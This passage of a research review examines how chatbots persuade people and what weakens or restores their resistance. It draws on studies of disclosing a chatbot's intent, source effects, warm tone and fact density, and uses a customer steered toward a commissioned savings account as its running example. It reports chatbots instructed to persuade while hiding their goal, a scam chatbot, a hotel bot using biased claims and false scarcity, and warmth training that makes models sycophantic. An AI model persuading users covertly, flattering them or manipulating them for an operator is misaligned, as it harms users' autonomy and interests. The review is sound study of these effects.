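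More recent programmes often teach people to recognise manipulative techniques in general, without defending any particular belief. Fransen and colleagues regard this as a different process from McGuire's and warn that information may still influence people who recognise it as misleading. In 2022 Jon Roozenbeek's team tested short videos about manipulation, with 29,116 participants in all, and had people sort manipulative social media posts from harmless ones. The videos did improve their ability to identify the techniques, by about 5% on average.

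The clearest test involving chatbots comes from *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which introduces LLMimic, a 15-minute game in which people play a language model in training. Players first predict the next word in a sentence, then imitate model answers, including persuasive messages about losing weight. Finally, they choose between pairs of answers to earn a higher reward, and see how a model can come to use emotional appeals and personal details. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI.

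Afterwards each of the 274 participants talked to one of three chatbots. One asked for donations to the charity Save the Children, one tried to get money out of them for no particular cause, and one helped them book a hotel while promoting "featured" options. Across all three chatbots, the game reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. For someone with an even chance of being persuaded without the game, playing it would lower that chance to about 37%. The estimate is imprecise, and the data only just rule out no effect.

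Players were less persuaded than non-players by the charity as well as by the scam. Fan and colleagues accept that the game seems to build a general resistance, whether the intent is manipulative or legitimate. They are encouraged that, among people who agreed to pay, players gave more to the charity than non-players did ($71.81 against $62.45) and less to the scam ($43.18 against $60.82). But nobody was spending real money, and only about a third of the non-players who met the scam chatbot agreed to pay it anything, so the averages for the scam come from few people.

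Players also rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful than non-players did (6.17 against 5.31 out of 7). The researchers treat this as a sign that people could still recognise ethical persuasion. That seems doubtful, because their own analysis of the conversations found that the hotel chatbot relied heavily on biased information and claims of scarcity. Players may have become harder to persuade without getting better at judging who deserved their trust.

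It is also unclear why the game worked. Players reported knowing more about AI afterwards, but this did not explain why fewer of them went along with the chatbots. Their trust in AI fell about as much as it did among people who watched the video.

### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Few of Mara's fellow customers will play a training game before asking about savings accounts, and they are more likely to see a notice on the screen. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested what such a notice has to contain.

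In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each talked to a chatbot about one of 60 policies. They rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade them with facts and evidence without revealing that goal. All participants were told that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions.

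- **No disclosure.** People saw an ordinary chat window.
- **AI label.** A card before the chat and a banner during it told people that they were talking to an AI, using the European Union's official badge.
- **Label plus intent.** The card also warned that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion and named the position it would argue for. It quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to keep quiet about its goal. The banner repeated that the chatbot was there to change their opinion.

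The server running the chatbot never received the condition, so the chatbot could not adjust to it.

| | No disclosure | AI label | Label plus intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the chatbot's position | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| People who openly disagreed in the chat | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy of the chatbot's claims | 96.3% | 95.6% | 95.2% |

The label alone made practically no difference. Nearly 98% of the people who saw it remembered it, but they learned little from it, because 98% of those who saw no label also knew they were talking to an AI. Telling people the chatbot's purpose halved its influence.

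Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured several kinds of resistance separately. Compared with the label alone, disclosing intent raised awareness of being persuaded by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, the sense of being manipulated by 0.62 and counterarguing by 0.49. Anger was 0.13 points higher than with the label alone, which was not statistically significant, and 0.15 points higher than with no disclosure at all, which was. Average anger stayed below 2 out of 7 in every group.

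The resistance that returned therefore looks more like scrutiny than reactance. A study using the standard combined measure could have recorded the rise in counterarguing as "reactance".

People also didn't have to dislike the chatbot to resist it. Their feelings towards it dropped only from about 63 to about 59 on a 100-point scale, and they wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure (3.4 on average, compared with 3.0). This is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about warm AI, because it suggests that people can become more critical of a chatbot while still getting on with it. However, the experiment didn't vary the chatbot's manner, so it can't show whether people would have resisted a colder one more from the start.

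The results also make it harder to say that the chatbot worked because people didn't notice it was persuading them. Even with no disclosure, average awareness of being persuaded was about 4.6 out of 7. Many people were partly aware of the persuasion and still moved 12.6 points. Among those who had read its instructions, the chatbot still produced half that movement.

### Judgement or discounting

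The arguments came from the same system in every condition, and their accuracy barely changed, so weaker arguments don't explain why people who knew the system's purpose resisted. They may have examined the arguments more carefully and found weaknesses, or they may have trusted everything the system said a bit less without examining any of it.

The measure of counterarguing doesn't settle this. One of its three items asks whether people looked for flaws in the arguments, which is scrutiny. The other two ask whether they argued back in their heads and thought of contradictory information, which someone might do just to avoid losing the argument. People also answered these questions after giving their final opinion of the policy, so some may have been explaining a decision they had already made.

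An automated check against the web found that about 96% of the chatbot's claims were accurate. A set of accurate claims can still mislead, so the halved effect doesn't necessarily mean that the warning made people ignore good information. The median conversation contained seven checkable claims. Imagine that twenty facts bear on a policy, ten on each side. An impartial adviser who picked seven of them at random would pick seven favourable ones less than once in 600 tries, so hearing seven favourable facts from that adviser would be strong evidence that the facts as a whole favour the policy. A chatbot instructed to support the policy can produce seven favourable facts every time, even when the facts are evenly split.

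Someone who learns of those orders therefore has a good reason to shift their view less, even if every claim is true and they check none of them. This discounting is a judgement about the source instead of the content. Nobody knows how large the discount should be. A shift of 6.3 points could be about right for a one-sided case, or still too much.

Some of the results look like a flat discount. The disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.2 points on the less persuadable half of the issues and by 7.6 on the more persuadable half, and the estimated effect went in the same direction on all 60. This uniformity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical method pulls the estimate for each issue towards the overall average. The conversations also contained so few false claims that people had little chance to show they could pick them out. A version in which the chatbot sometimes lied would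 be more informative, as would one that put the same warning on a chatbot with balanced instructions. If people discounted the balanced chatbot just as heavily, they would be responding to the warning rather than to what the chatbot said.

The warning told people what the chatbot intended and also that it had instructions to hide its goal. The secrecy may put people off more than the goal itself, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't separate the two effects. They also chose issues on which an earlier study had found chatbots to be persuasive, and required participants to stay for at least two rounds. Outside an experiment, some people would read the warning and leave, while others would see it so often that they stopped noticing it.

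Disclosure worked much better here than in the Bayreuth experiment on savings plans. The most obvious difference is that the British participants, unlike those in Bayreuth, knew which way the chatbot was pushing. That this explains the better result is only a plausible guess, because the British study measured opinions about policies and the Bayreuth study measured a choice between two funds.

If it is right, telling Mara that "we may receive commission from some partners" will do little to help her, and telling her that the operator gets paid only if she switches will help more. Even then, she knows to trust the recommendation less, but not what to look for in the offer. If she relies on distrust alone, her decision will depend on how strong it is, not on whether the offer is sound. The commission gives her a reason to read the terms, which is the only way she can find out whether the 4%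 lasts.

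## Whether people argue less with a machine

Besides reading the terms, Mara could challenge the assistant. If she said that rates like that usually expire, it would have to either admit that this one does or repeat the false claim. Premise 2 implies that she won't challenge it, both because of the assistant's manner and because it is a machine. These two claims need separate tests, since people and machines can each be charming or curt.

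Comparing chatbots with people doesn't isolate the effect of being a machine, because the two also write different things. In Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, the sociologist Robb Willer describes people rating political appeals without knowing who had written them. Raters credited the strength of the human appeals to stories and personal experience, and that of the AI appeals to logic and clear facts. A cleaner method is to have a language model write everything and vary only what people believe about the author.

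### Listening instead of arguing

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes a series of experiments that Tomaino and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. They instructed an AI to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either a person or an AI. When participants thought they were talking to an AI, they argued back less and were easier to persuade. They disagreed openly less often, used fewer negations and fewer words like "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. *From People to Prompts* doesn't report the size of these differences.

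The proposed explanation is that people enjoy changing someone's mind and doubt that they can change an AI's. Suppose a friend tells Mara to move her savings. She replies that her bank has never let her down. The friend says her loyalty earns her no interest, and Mara answers that she can at least get at her money quickly. By the end of the conversation she has several reasons for staying, some of them new to her, and is more attached to the account than before. When an AI assistant gives her the same advice, she sees no point in arguing, so she never comes up with those reasons.

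The AI's advantage over a human source shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and when they gave participants the goal of persuading their partner. It disappeared when participants received a message they couldn't answer. This suggests that the advantage came from people's habit of arguing with other people, not from any special authority of machines. If participants had simply believed machines more, they should also have believed a machine's message more when they couldn't answer it.

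These results matter for premise 4, which concerns influence that a person *could not* notice and resist. Participants started arguing with the AI again once they had a reason to, so they had not lost the ability.

It is also unclear whether arguing more would have done them any good. In her replies to her friend, Mara never raises the question of whether the 4% lasts. She is defending a position, and she would do it equally well against a good offer and a bad one. Her most useful reply would be "How long does the rate last?", which contains no negation, no "but" and no defence of her own view. Arguing, as Tomaino and Jung counted it, could therefore fall without people asking fewer useful questions. They might even ask more, if they take in more of what they hear when they aren't preparing a rebuttal. Or they might simply agree. To find out, researchers would have to vary whether the AI's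 case was sound, as in the test of reactance proposed earlier.

### Less suspicion of a motive

Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025), in *Receptive to AI*, offer a different explanation for the same openness. In four studies with about 2,100 participants, they showed people messages that contradicted their views and varied only the supposed source. The first two studies used messages about universal healthcare. One compared ChatGPT with another participant as the source, and the other compared ChatGPT with an expert. Higher ratings in the table mean more of the quality being rated.

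| Supposed source | Biased | Informative | Intent on persuading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.14 | 6.16 | 5.17 |
| Another participant | 4.64 | 5.30 | 5.59 |
| ChatGPT | 4.21 | 6.35 | 5.26 |
| Expert | 5.06 | 5.82 | 6.54 |

People thought ChatGPT was less biased and less intent on persuading them than either human source, and more informative than even the expert. They still thought it had some wish to persuade them, and rated its persuasive intent only 0.42 points below the other participant's. The gap with the expert was three times as large, mostly because the expert seemed much keener to persuade than the other participant did.

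The other two studies measured how receptive people felt. People were more open to a message about vaccination when they thought it came from Google's chatbot Bard than when they thought it came from a social media influencer. They were also more receptive to a message about gun control when it was attributed to an AI model rather than an advocacy group, and they felt slightly warmer towards the other side afterwards (40.5 compared with 36.0 on a feeling thermometer). But people expect influencers and advocacy groups to have an agenda, so the AI may have done better mainly because the other sources seemed biased. A neutral human source, such as a librarian, might have done just as well.

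If Lu and colleagues are right, Mara might be less guarded because she assumes that the assistant has nothing to gain. That assumption is reasonable when nobody is paying for the recommendation. When the operator earns a commission, the assumption is wrong, and the assistant's apparent lack of motive makes the operator's motive harder to notice.

### Pointless to argue, or no reason to

Tomaino's explanation is about what Mara thinks she would achieve by arguing, while the one from Lu and colleagues is about what she thinks the speaker knows and wants. Both predict that she will be more open to a machine than to a typical person, but their predictions differ in other situations.

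| Situation | If arguing with a machine seems pointless | If a machine seems impartial |
|---|---|---|
| The partner is a person who never changes their mind | People argue less and give way more | People argue as much as ever, or more |
| People learn that the AI revises its view when it hears good reasons | They argue more | Little changes |
| People learn that the AI works for one side | They argue no more than before, and perhaps less | They argue more |
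| People read a one-way message | Thinking that an AI wrote it makes no difference | Thinking that an AI wrote it still helps |

A stubborn person would be the most informative case, because their closed mind makes arguing with them look futile but also makes them look biased. An experimenter could tell participants that their human partner has held the same opinion for twenty years and has never conceded a point.

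There is already some evidence on how people respond when they learn that an AI works for one side. In the British experiment on disclosure, learning the chatbot's instructions made people about twice as likely to disagree openly, even though it gave them every reason to think the chatbot would not change its position. Tomaino's explanation doesn't predict that. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, published in October 2026, 2,144 people talked to ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists. Warning them that it was biased towards the other political party made it 28% less persuasive.

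These experiments show that people respond to a motive or bias when someone points it out, but not that people who hear nothing about motives assume there are none. British participants who saw no disclosure were already fairly aware that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

The AI's advantage with one-way messages vanished in Tomaino and Jung's experiment but persisted in the studies by Lu and colleagues, most likely because the two teams measured different things. People can feel open to a message without changing their minds, and Lu and colleagues describe their evidence on attitude change as preliminary. Both explanations could be partly right. People may be willing to hear a machine out because it seems impartial, and may not answer back because arguing with it seems futile.

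For Mara, the two explanations suggest different remedies. If she thinks arguing is pointless, it would help to tell her that the assistant will reconsider if she gives it a reason. If she thinks nobody has a stake in her decision, she needs to know who makes money from it.

### Experiments where being a machine didn't help

Other researchers have looked for an advantage that machines have over human persuaders and not found one. Their work grew out of *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), in which 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with the language model GPT-4 Turbo. The conversations reduced their belief by about 20%. The machine may have persuaded them because it seemed impartial, or because they could back down in front of it without embarrassment.

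Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people. Some believed a conspiracy theory, and others held another belief that experts reject, such as a pseudoscientific claim. Everyone had a short exchange with GPT-4o, which the researchers introduced as either an AI or an "expert". They also varied whether it wrote in a more human style. Confidence fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs. Neither the introduction nor the style made a significant difference.

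Participants in the two groups also used argument connectives, words that link one step of an argument to the next, at similar rates. This is the result that conflicts most directly with Tomaino and Jung's, because it concerns how people argued and not just whether they changed their minds.

One weakness is that an "expert" need not be human. In comments afterwards, 45% of the people in that group clearly described their partner as a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. The word "expert" may also have affected how people argued. If people think they are no more likely to change an expert's mind than a machine's, then on Tomaino's explanation they might treat the two alike, though they would still argue with an ordinary person.

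Studies that rely on people's guesses about whether their partner is an AI provide weaker evidence than studies in which researchers tell them. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), people who believed their debate opponent was an AI agreed with it more. But they formed that belief themselves, perhaps because losing an argument to a machine is easier to accept than losing to a stranger. Boissin and colleagues found no such pattern in their data.

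Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested one-way messages on four American policy questions, such as whether colleges may pay student athletes. They told some of their 1,601 participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, support for the policy rose by 9.7 points out of 100. It rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from a 2.9-point disadvantage for the AI label to a 0.8-point advantage, so any extra influence from attributing the message to a machine was probably small here.

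This fits what Tomaino and Jung found when people could not reply. But Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose topics that people don't argue about much, so there may have been little resistance for an AI label to remove. They also collected their data in 2024, and opinions of AI may have changed since.

### A machine that seemed less neutral

The strongest evidence against a machine advantage comes from Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. They had expected the machine to have an advantage because it would seem less threatening to people's freedom, embarrass them less and look more neutral.

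About 550 people who believed a conspiracy theory about COVID-19 took part. Some discussed it with a chatbot that the researchers introduced as an AI. Others had the same kind of conversation but thought their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. A control group did not discuss the theory. Belief fell by about 7 points out of 100 among people who knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person.

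The results also did not support the explanations that Ballot and colleagues had proposed. People found the AI *more* threatening to their freedom, more likely to make them lose face and considerably less neutral than the supposed human. The two groups did not clearly differ in how much they counterargued. In their statistical model, perceived neutrality accounted for 3.9 points of the human label's 5.9-point advantage.

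People rated their partner's neutrality after the conversation, so those it persuaded may have called it neutral because they now agreed with it. The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted that their supposedly human partner was human. People who see through a cover story may be harder to persuade in general, and removing them only from the human group would make the human label look more effective than it was. Those 87 resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but the researchers did not compare how suspicious they were by temperament.

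Even so, the result fits well with Lu and colleagues' explanation. In both studies, people were more open to the source that seemed more neutral, but participants in the two studies differed on which source that was. Lu and colleagues used the names of early systems such as Bard, which Google has since renamed. Ballot and colleagues suggest that disappointing experiences with chatbots and bad press may have made people warier in the meantime, especially about health. If so, a machine's advantage depends on its reputation, and AI companies can lose that advantage. Mara's openness to financial advice from an assistant may likewise depend on what she has recently read about such assistants.

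The idea that people treat experts and machines alike can't explain why the human partners did better in this experiment, because those partners were not experts. The subject might explain it, since people may care more about who is speaking when their health is at stake, and the same could be true of their savings.

### Committed believers

Facts seem to matter more than who presents them. *Just the Facts* (2026) compared several versions of the debunking chatbot, including one that had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. That version reduced conspiracy beliefs by about 7 points less than the standard one, although people were still talking to a machine. Cutting the chatbot's replies to about half their length did not detectably weaken it, and belief still fell by nearly 14 points. If people had given in mainly because arguing with a machine seemed pointless,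 removing the evidence should have weakened the chatbot much less.

An average fall in belief also hides the people who resisted. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) analysed the published transcripts from the study by Costello and colleagues. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, they report that resistance played a central part for the participants most invested in a conspiracy theory.

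Some of these participants treated the chatbot as a naive person. One complained that it accepted whatever anyone wrote or told it. Another wrote, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Wardle and colleagues call this negative anthropomorphism, in which people attribute human failings to a machine and dismiss what it says because of them. So not everyone sees a chatbot as a neutral source of information, and an upbeat outlook can lead people to dismiss it.

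These transcripts count against the stronger claim in premise 2 that machine delivery *keeps* resistance from arising. They don't refute Tomaino and Jung, because everyone in the original study knew they were talking to an AI, and the same believers might have argued even more with a person. University of Michigan researchers have also found that people turn against chatbots that disagree with them on social issues, according to Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026).

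The believers' resistance was also not obviously good. Calling the chatbot naive is an easy way to dismiss it without considering any of its evidence. Another participant objected that official government sources don't prove transparency, which is at least a reason to doubt some of the evidence.

### Disapproval before the conversation starts

People may object to AI persuasion in principle and still be persuaded by it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom were asked to imagine that a political campaign contacted them about an issue they cared about. The campaign wanted either to inform or to persuade them, and used either a human campaigner or a chatbot.

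In both countries people judged openly persuasive contact to be less acceptable than informative contact and more threatening to their autonomy. They also thought it did less good, trusted the organisation behind it less and were more inclined to avoid such campaigns in future. Using a chatbot instead of a human also worsened all five judgements. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people object to open persuasion because an announced attempt to persuade them arouses reactance, and to chatbots because they seem the wrong sort of thing to be doing the persuading. A human campaigner may believe what they say, and people can hold them to account for it.

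Nobody in this experiment talked to a chatbot. In a later British experiment by the same two researchers, people did, and telling them that their partner was an AI made practically no difference to how far their views moved. Disapproval in advance therefore doesn't seem to lead reliably to resistance during a conversation. One possible reason is that once people are considering a particular argument, they care less about whether a machine ought to be making it. Another is that those who object most would never have started the conversation outside an experiment.

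This is awkward for anyone who wants to judge legitimacy by people's reactions. Mara might go along with the assistant without objecting and still say, if asked, that a bank should not use a chatbot to persuade her, so her lack of resistance would not be a sign that she approves of the method.

Premise 2 therefore holds only in a weak form as far as the source is concerned. In some conversations people make less effort to argue with a machine, but they start arguing again when they think it might work or when they learn what the machine is for. In others they argue just as much, or trust the machine less than they would a person. If Mara never asks how long the 4% lasts, talking to a machine is unlikely to be the whole reason.

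## Whether a warm manner weakens scrutiny

The assistant's friendly tone could be another part of the reason. It might keep Mara from getting annoyed, discourage her from checking the rate, or make her more willing to accept what the assistant says. Each effect can occur without the others. She could be in a good mood and still read the terms, or she could read them, find them confusing, and accept the assistant's claims because it has been nice to her.

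A fall in irritation matters to the argument about missing resistance only if scrutiny also falls. In 2026, several research teams varied a chatbot's tone while keeping its message roughly the same, and their results conflict.

### Less irritation, but no less thought

Gentle wording seems to make people less irritable. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, asked 158 people in the United States to imagine they were about to ignore advice they had earlier decided to follow. In one scenario they wanted fast food despite a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and in another they planned to fly to see a relative after resolving to cut their emissions. A chatbot then tried to change their minds in one of three styles. In the direct style, it told them what they should not do and what they should do instead. In the polite style, it suggested an alternative. In the third, it faked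 slips of the tongue, voicing a criticism among "ums" and then making a milder suggestion.

| Average rating out of 7 | Direct | Polite | Slips of the tongue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Felt threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Stopping to think and paying attention | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |

The polite chatbot aroused the least reactance, and people found it the most persuasive. When asked how the message had affected their plans, people said they would change them in 33% of answers about the polite chatbot and 11% of answers about the direct one. One participant wanted to stay up watching television just to spite the direct chatbot, while admitting that it was right.

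The differences in the last row of the table are small enough to be due to chance, so they give no sign that the polite chatbot made people think less, as it should have if irritation were what makes people think. This evidence is weak because it comes from people's own ratings of whether the message made them stop and think and whether it grabbed their attention, and neither rating shows that they examined the advice. The advice was also sensible in every scenario, so the polite chatbot's success meant that more people intended to do something worthwhile. Cox and colleagues didn't test whether politeness would have increased people's intention to follow bad advice just as much.

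Many participants found the polite chatbot bland, and one expected to forget what it had said. Boredom can also stop people from examining a message.

A pleasant tone doesn't always prevent reactance either. *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, began with a 12-person trial of a chatbot that held a fixed position on moral dilemmas. In about 27% of cases, people moved away from its advice. They called it stubborn, and one complained that it tried to be agreeable but left them to make all the concessions. A kind assistant that keeps steering Mara back to the new account might annoy her for the same reason.

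### Agreeing with a warm chatbot when it is wrong

Feeling less annoyed does no harm if people still catch mistakes. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard trivia questions, such as which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror (bottlenose dolphins, though many sources name Asian elephants). Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. A warm and a neutral chatbot gave the same answers, but the warm one opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and ended by offering to explore the topic further. People could look things up wherever they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

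When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would choose its answer. Someone with a 50% chance of choosing the neutral chatbot's wrong answer would have about a 67% chance of choosing the warm one's. But the data are compatible with anything from a very slight increase in the odds to an almost fourfold one.

Yazan and colleagues think that warmth influences people who are unsure. In their account, participants who found conflicting sources tended to side with the warm chatbot, without noticing that its tone had influenced them. But the effect was nearly as large when the chatbot was right. In those cases warmth raised the odds of agreement by a factor of 1.9, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance. It seems safer to conclude that warmth made people agree more in general. If so, it would make them follow more advice, both good and bad, without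 much changing their ability to tell the two apart.

Warmth had no detectable effect on people's accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. They could still have been agreeing with more of its mistakes, because each question had four options and someone who rejected the chatbot's answer could pick another wrong one.

Warmth had no detectable effect on checking either, but this result deserves limited weight because people's habits were very fixed. Of the 199 people, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never opened one, which left little room to see a change. The data are compatible with anything from a 90% cut in the odds of opening a website to a tripling of them. So the study gives some reason to think that people side with a warm chatbot more often, but it doesn't show whether they check it less.

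People who checked a larger number of ordinary websites were no more accurate, possibly because the researchers had used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. A quick search could easily reinforce the mistake. Mara is better placed, because she could find out how long the 4% lasts from the account's own terms.

News outlets covered a related finding in September 2026. It comes from a paper by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, according to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State University report. *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (Век, 2026), a Russian news report, describes the experiment. Liao and Sundar told 477 American adults that they were testing a new health assistant called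 Aida, but everyone saw a scripted conversation in which some of Aida's answers contained false health claims. One version of Aida greeted people, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if typing. The other did none of this.

The chatty version weakened people's belief that machines are cold and mechanical, and the weaker a person's belief, the more they trusted Aida. It did not make Aida seem more accurate or more objective. If the result is right, a conversational manner wins trust by weakening a reason for distrust, which is closer to premise 2 than anything in the trivia experiment. But Liao and Sundar randomised the chatty manner and only measured the beliefs about machines, so part of the link between those beliefs and trust could come from trust in Aida weakening the beliefs.

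The experiment also varied whether people could check the claims. Some had no means of checking, some saw a button that didn't work, some had to check, and some could choose whether to. People who checked found the information much less credible, while the broken button made almost no difference. Of the 122 people who could choose, 61 checked. That figure combines both versions of Aida, so it doesn't show whether small talk made people less likely to check.

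### Warmth that made no difference or got in the way

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), from the team that ran the trivia experiment, found almost the opposite when a chatbot argued for a position. In the study, 407 people in the UK read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to an assistant that argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and decided and rated again.

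The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone. Its manner was either neutral or warm, and the warm version added greetings, praise and emojis. It either explained its points in general terms or personalised them with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies.

| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | Share of initial approvers who switched to rejecting |
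|---|---|---|
| Neutral, general | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Neutral, personalised | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, general | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Warm, personalised | 8.2 points | 56% |

The assistant with neither warmth nor personal references shifted people's confidence the most. Adding either one alone cut the shift by about two thirds. Adding both produced a larger shift than adding just one, but no larger than the plain version's. These differences in style had no detectable effect on people's decisions.

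Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise and personal references may have revealed an intention to persuade, and that emojis may have made the assistant look less competent. They didn't test either idea. The first would complicate premise 2, because it implies that warmth can cause resistance by alerting people to a motive. For example, Mara might well wonder why a savings assistant is praising her question.

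Oleksa's main experiment found no clear effect in either direction. It gave 108 people four moral dilemmas, including whether a junior accountant should report the mentor who had helped her get her job. People marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100, received a chatbot's advice, could discuss it, and then marked their view again. Oleksa measured how far they moved as a fraction of the distance to the advice:

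weight of advice = (first view − final view) ÷ (first view − advice)

The score measures how far someone moves toward the advice, so a person who starts at 40, hears advice of 60 and ends at 50 scores 0.5. The average scores were 0.19 with a neutral chatbot, 0.26 with a warm one, and 0.14 with one that said "we" and "us" as though it shared the problem. These differences could easily be due to chance.

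However, the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of warmth, because people didn't find the chatbot instructed to be warm any warmer than the neutral one. They rated it 4.04 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.37. The chatbot that talked about "we" scored 3.60 for a sense of facing the problem together, almost the same as the neutral chatbot's 3.58. The sample was also too small to rule out either that the warm instructions doubled the chatbot's influence or that they reduced it by about 40%.

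Two other results are worth following up. Among people who began less sure of their view, the warm chatbot had more influence than the neutral one (0.28 against 0.11), while confident people showed no such difference. That fits the idea that warmth sways the uncertain, but it was one of about sixteen comparisons, and Oleksa warns that it would not survive a correction for that number. People also talked to the warm chatbot for longer, typically sending three messages instead of one, which gave them more chances to object. Longer conversations were not associated with larger changes of mind.

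### Why the findings differ

Warmth meant different things in these experiments. In the trivia and flood experiments it meant emojis and praise. Oleksa's chatbot expressed care through its wording, and Aida made small talk and remembered what people had said. An emoji takes no effort and may look like decoration, whereas remembering Mara's worry about withdrawal fees would suggest that the assistant had paid attention. No study here tested attentiveness over weeks of use, when a chatbot's manner might matter most.

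People also rated the neutral chatbots above the midpoint for warmth, at 4.78 out of 7 in the trivia experiment and 4.49 in the flood experiment. So these studies mostly compared a friendly chatbot with an even friendlier one, and they show fairly little about what would happen if Mara's assistant were curt. If ordinary politeness already has whatever effect warmth can have, adding more warmth would make no difference, and premise 2 could still be true of ordinary politeness.

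The trivia and flood experiments may conflict because the chatbot had a different task in each. In the trivia experiment it answered a question, and its enthusiasm may have come across as good service. In the flood experiment it argued against experts, and the same enthusiasm may have looked like salesmanship. This explanation seems likelier than the idea that warmth helps only when people have no opinion of their own, which can't account for the conflict because few people have firm views on mirror tests for dolphins or on a fictional flood barrier. Mara's assistant answers her question with a sales pitch, so its warmth may help the operator if she sees only an answer but backfire if she sees the pitch.

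The studies also measured different outcomes, which don't always change together. In the flood experiment, warmth changed people's confidence but not their decisions. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people each talked to one of eight chatbots about giving to charity. People trusted the pessimistic chatbots less and thought them less competent, yet tended to donate more after talking to them, perhaps because the pessimism made the cause seem more urgent. Trust ratings are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people do.

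Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research, close to Mara's case, in which people trusted an outgoing AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was objectively worse. Misplaced trust is worrying, but it does not necessarily lead someone to move her savings.

Most of these experiments also changed only the tone of the message. That is the right way to isolate tone, but it may miss how warmth works in real products. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more likely to tell people what they want to hear. If Mara says she is pleased to have found a permanent 4% rate, a model with this training might be less likely to correct her. Even if she scrutinized its answers as carefully as ever, she would be worse off because the answers were worse.

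### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Tone therefore seems too weak and too unpredictable to explain why chatbots sometimes change people's minds so much. The largest study of the question, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), points to information instead. In its three experiments, almost 77,000 people talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues.

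The researchers gave the models different instructions. One told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and another told it to concentrate on facts and evidence. Others told it to use approaches such as storytelling, moral appeals or "deep canvassing", a campaigning technique in which the persuader draws out the other person's views and experiences before making a case. The instruction to use facts and evidence worked best, increasing persuasion by 27% over the instruction just to be persuasive. Deep canvassing, which depends most on rapport, did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring messages to the individual added little. Models that made more checkable claims in a conversation were generally more persuasive.

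Further work by Hackenburg and colleagues in June 2026, which included expert human persuaders, also suggests that persuasion depends on the amount of information rather than rapport. This fits the Bayreuth experiment, where cheerful wording didn't explain the chatbot's influence.

Rapport may still matter. A model that follows a deep-canvassing script for a few minutes may build very little of it, partly because the model has no experiences to share. Since chatbots are usually friendly by default, the models that recited facts were probably friendly too, and people may take in a long list of facts more readily from a pleasant source. To find out, researchers would have to vary the number of facts and the tone separately, and include at least one chatbot that people actually find cold.

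The amount of information may not be quite the right explanation either. An instruction to use evidence adds claims, but it may also make the arguments more relevant or better organised. The chatbot that debunked conspiracy theories was not detectably less effective when its replies were shorter, but it was less effective without its evidence. One good reason may therefore persuade people more than several mediocre ones. Mara, for example, would probably care more about the difference between 2% and 4% than about any number of remarks on the bank's mobile app.

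### More claims than anyone can check

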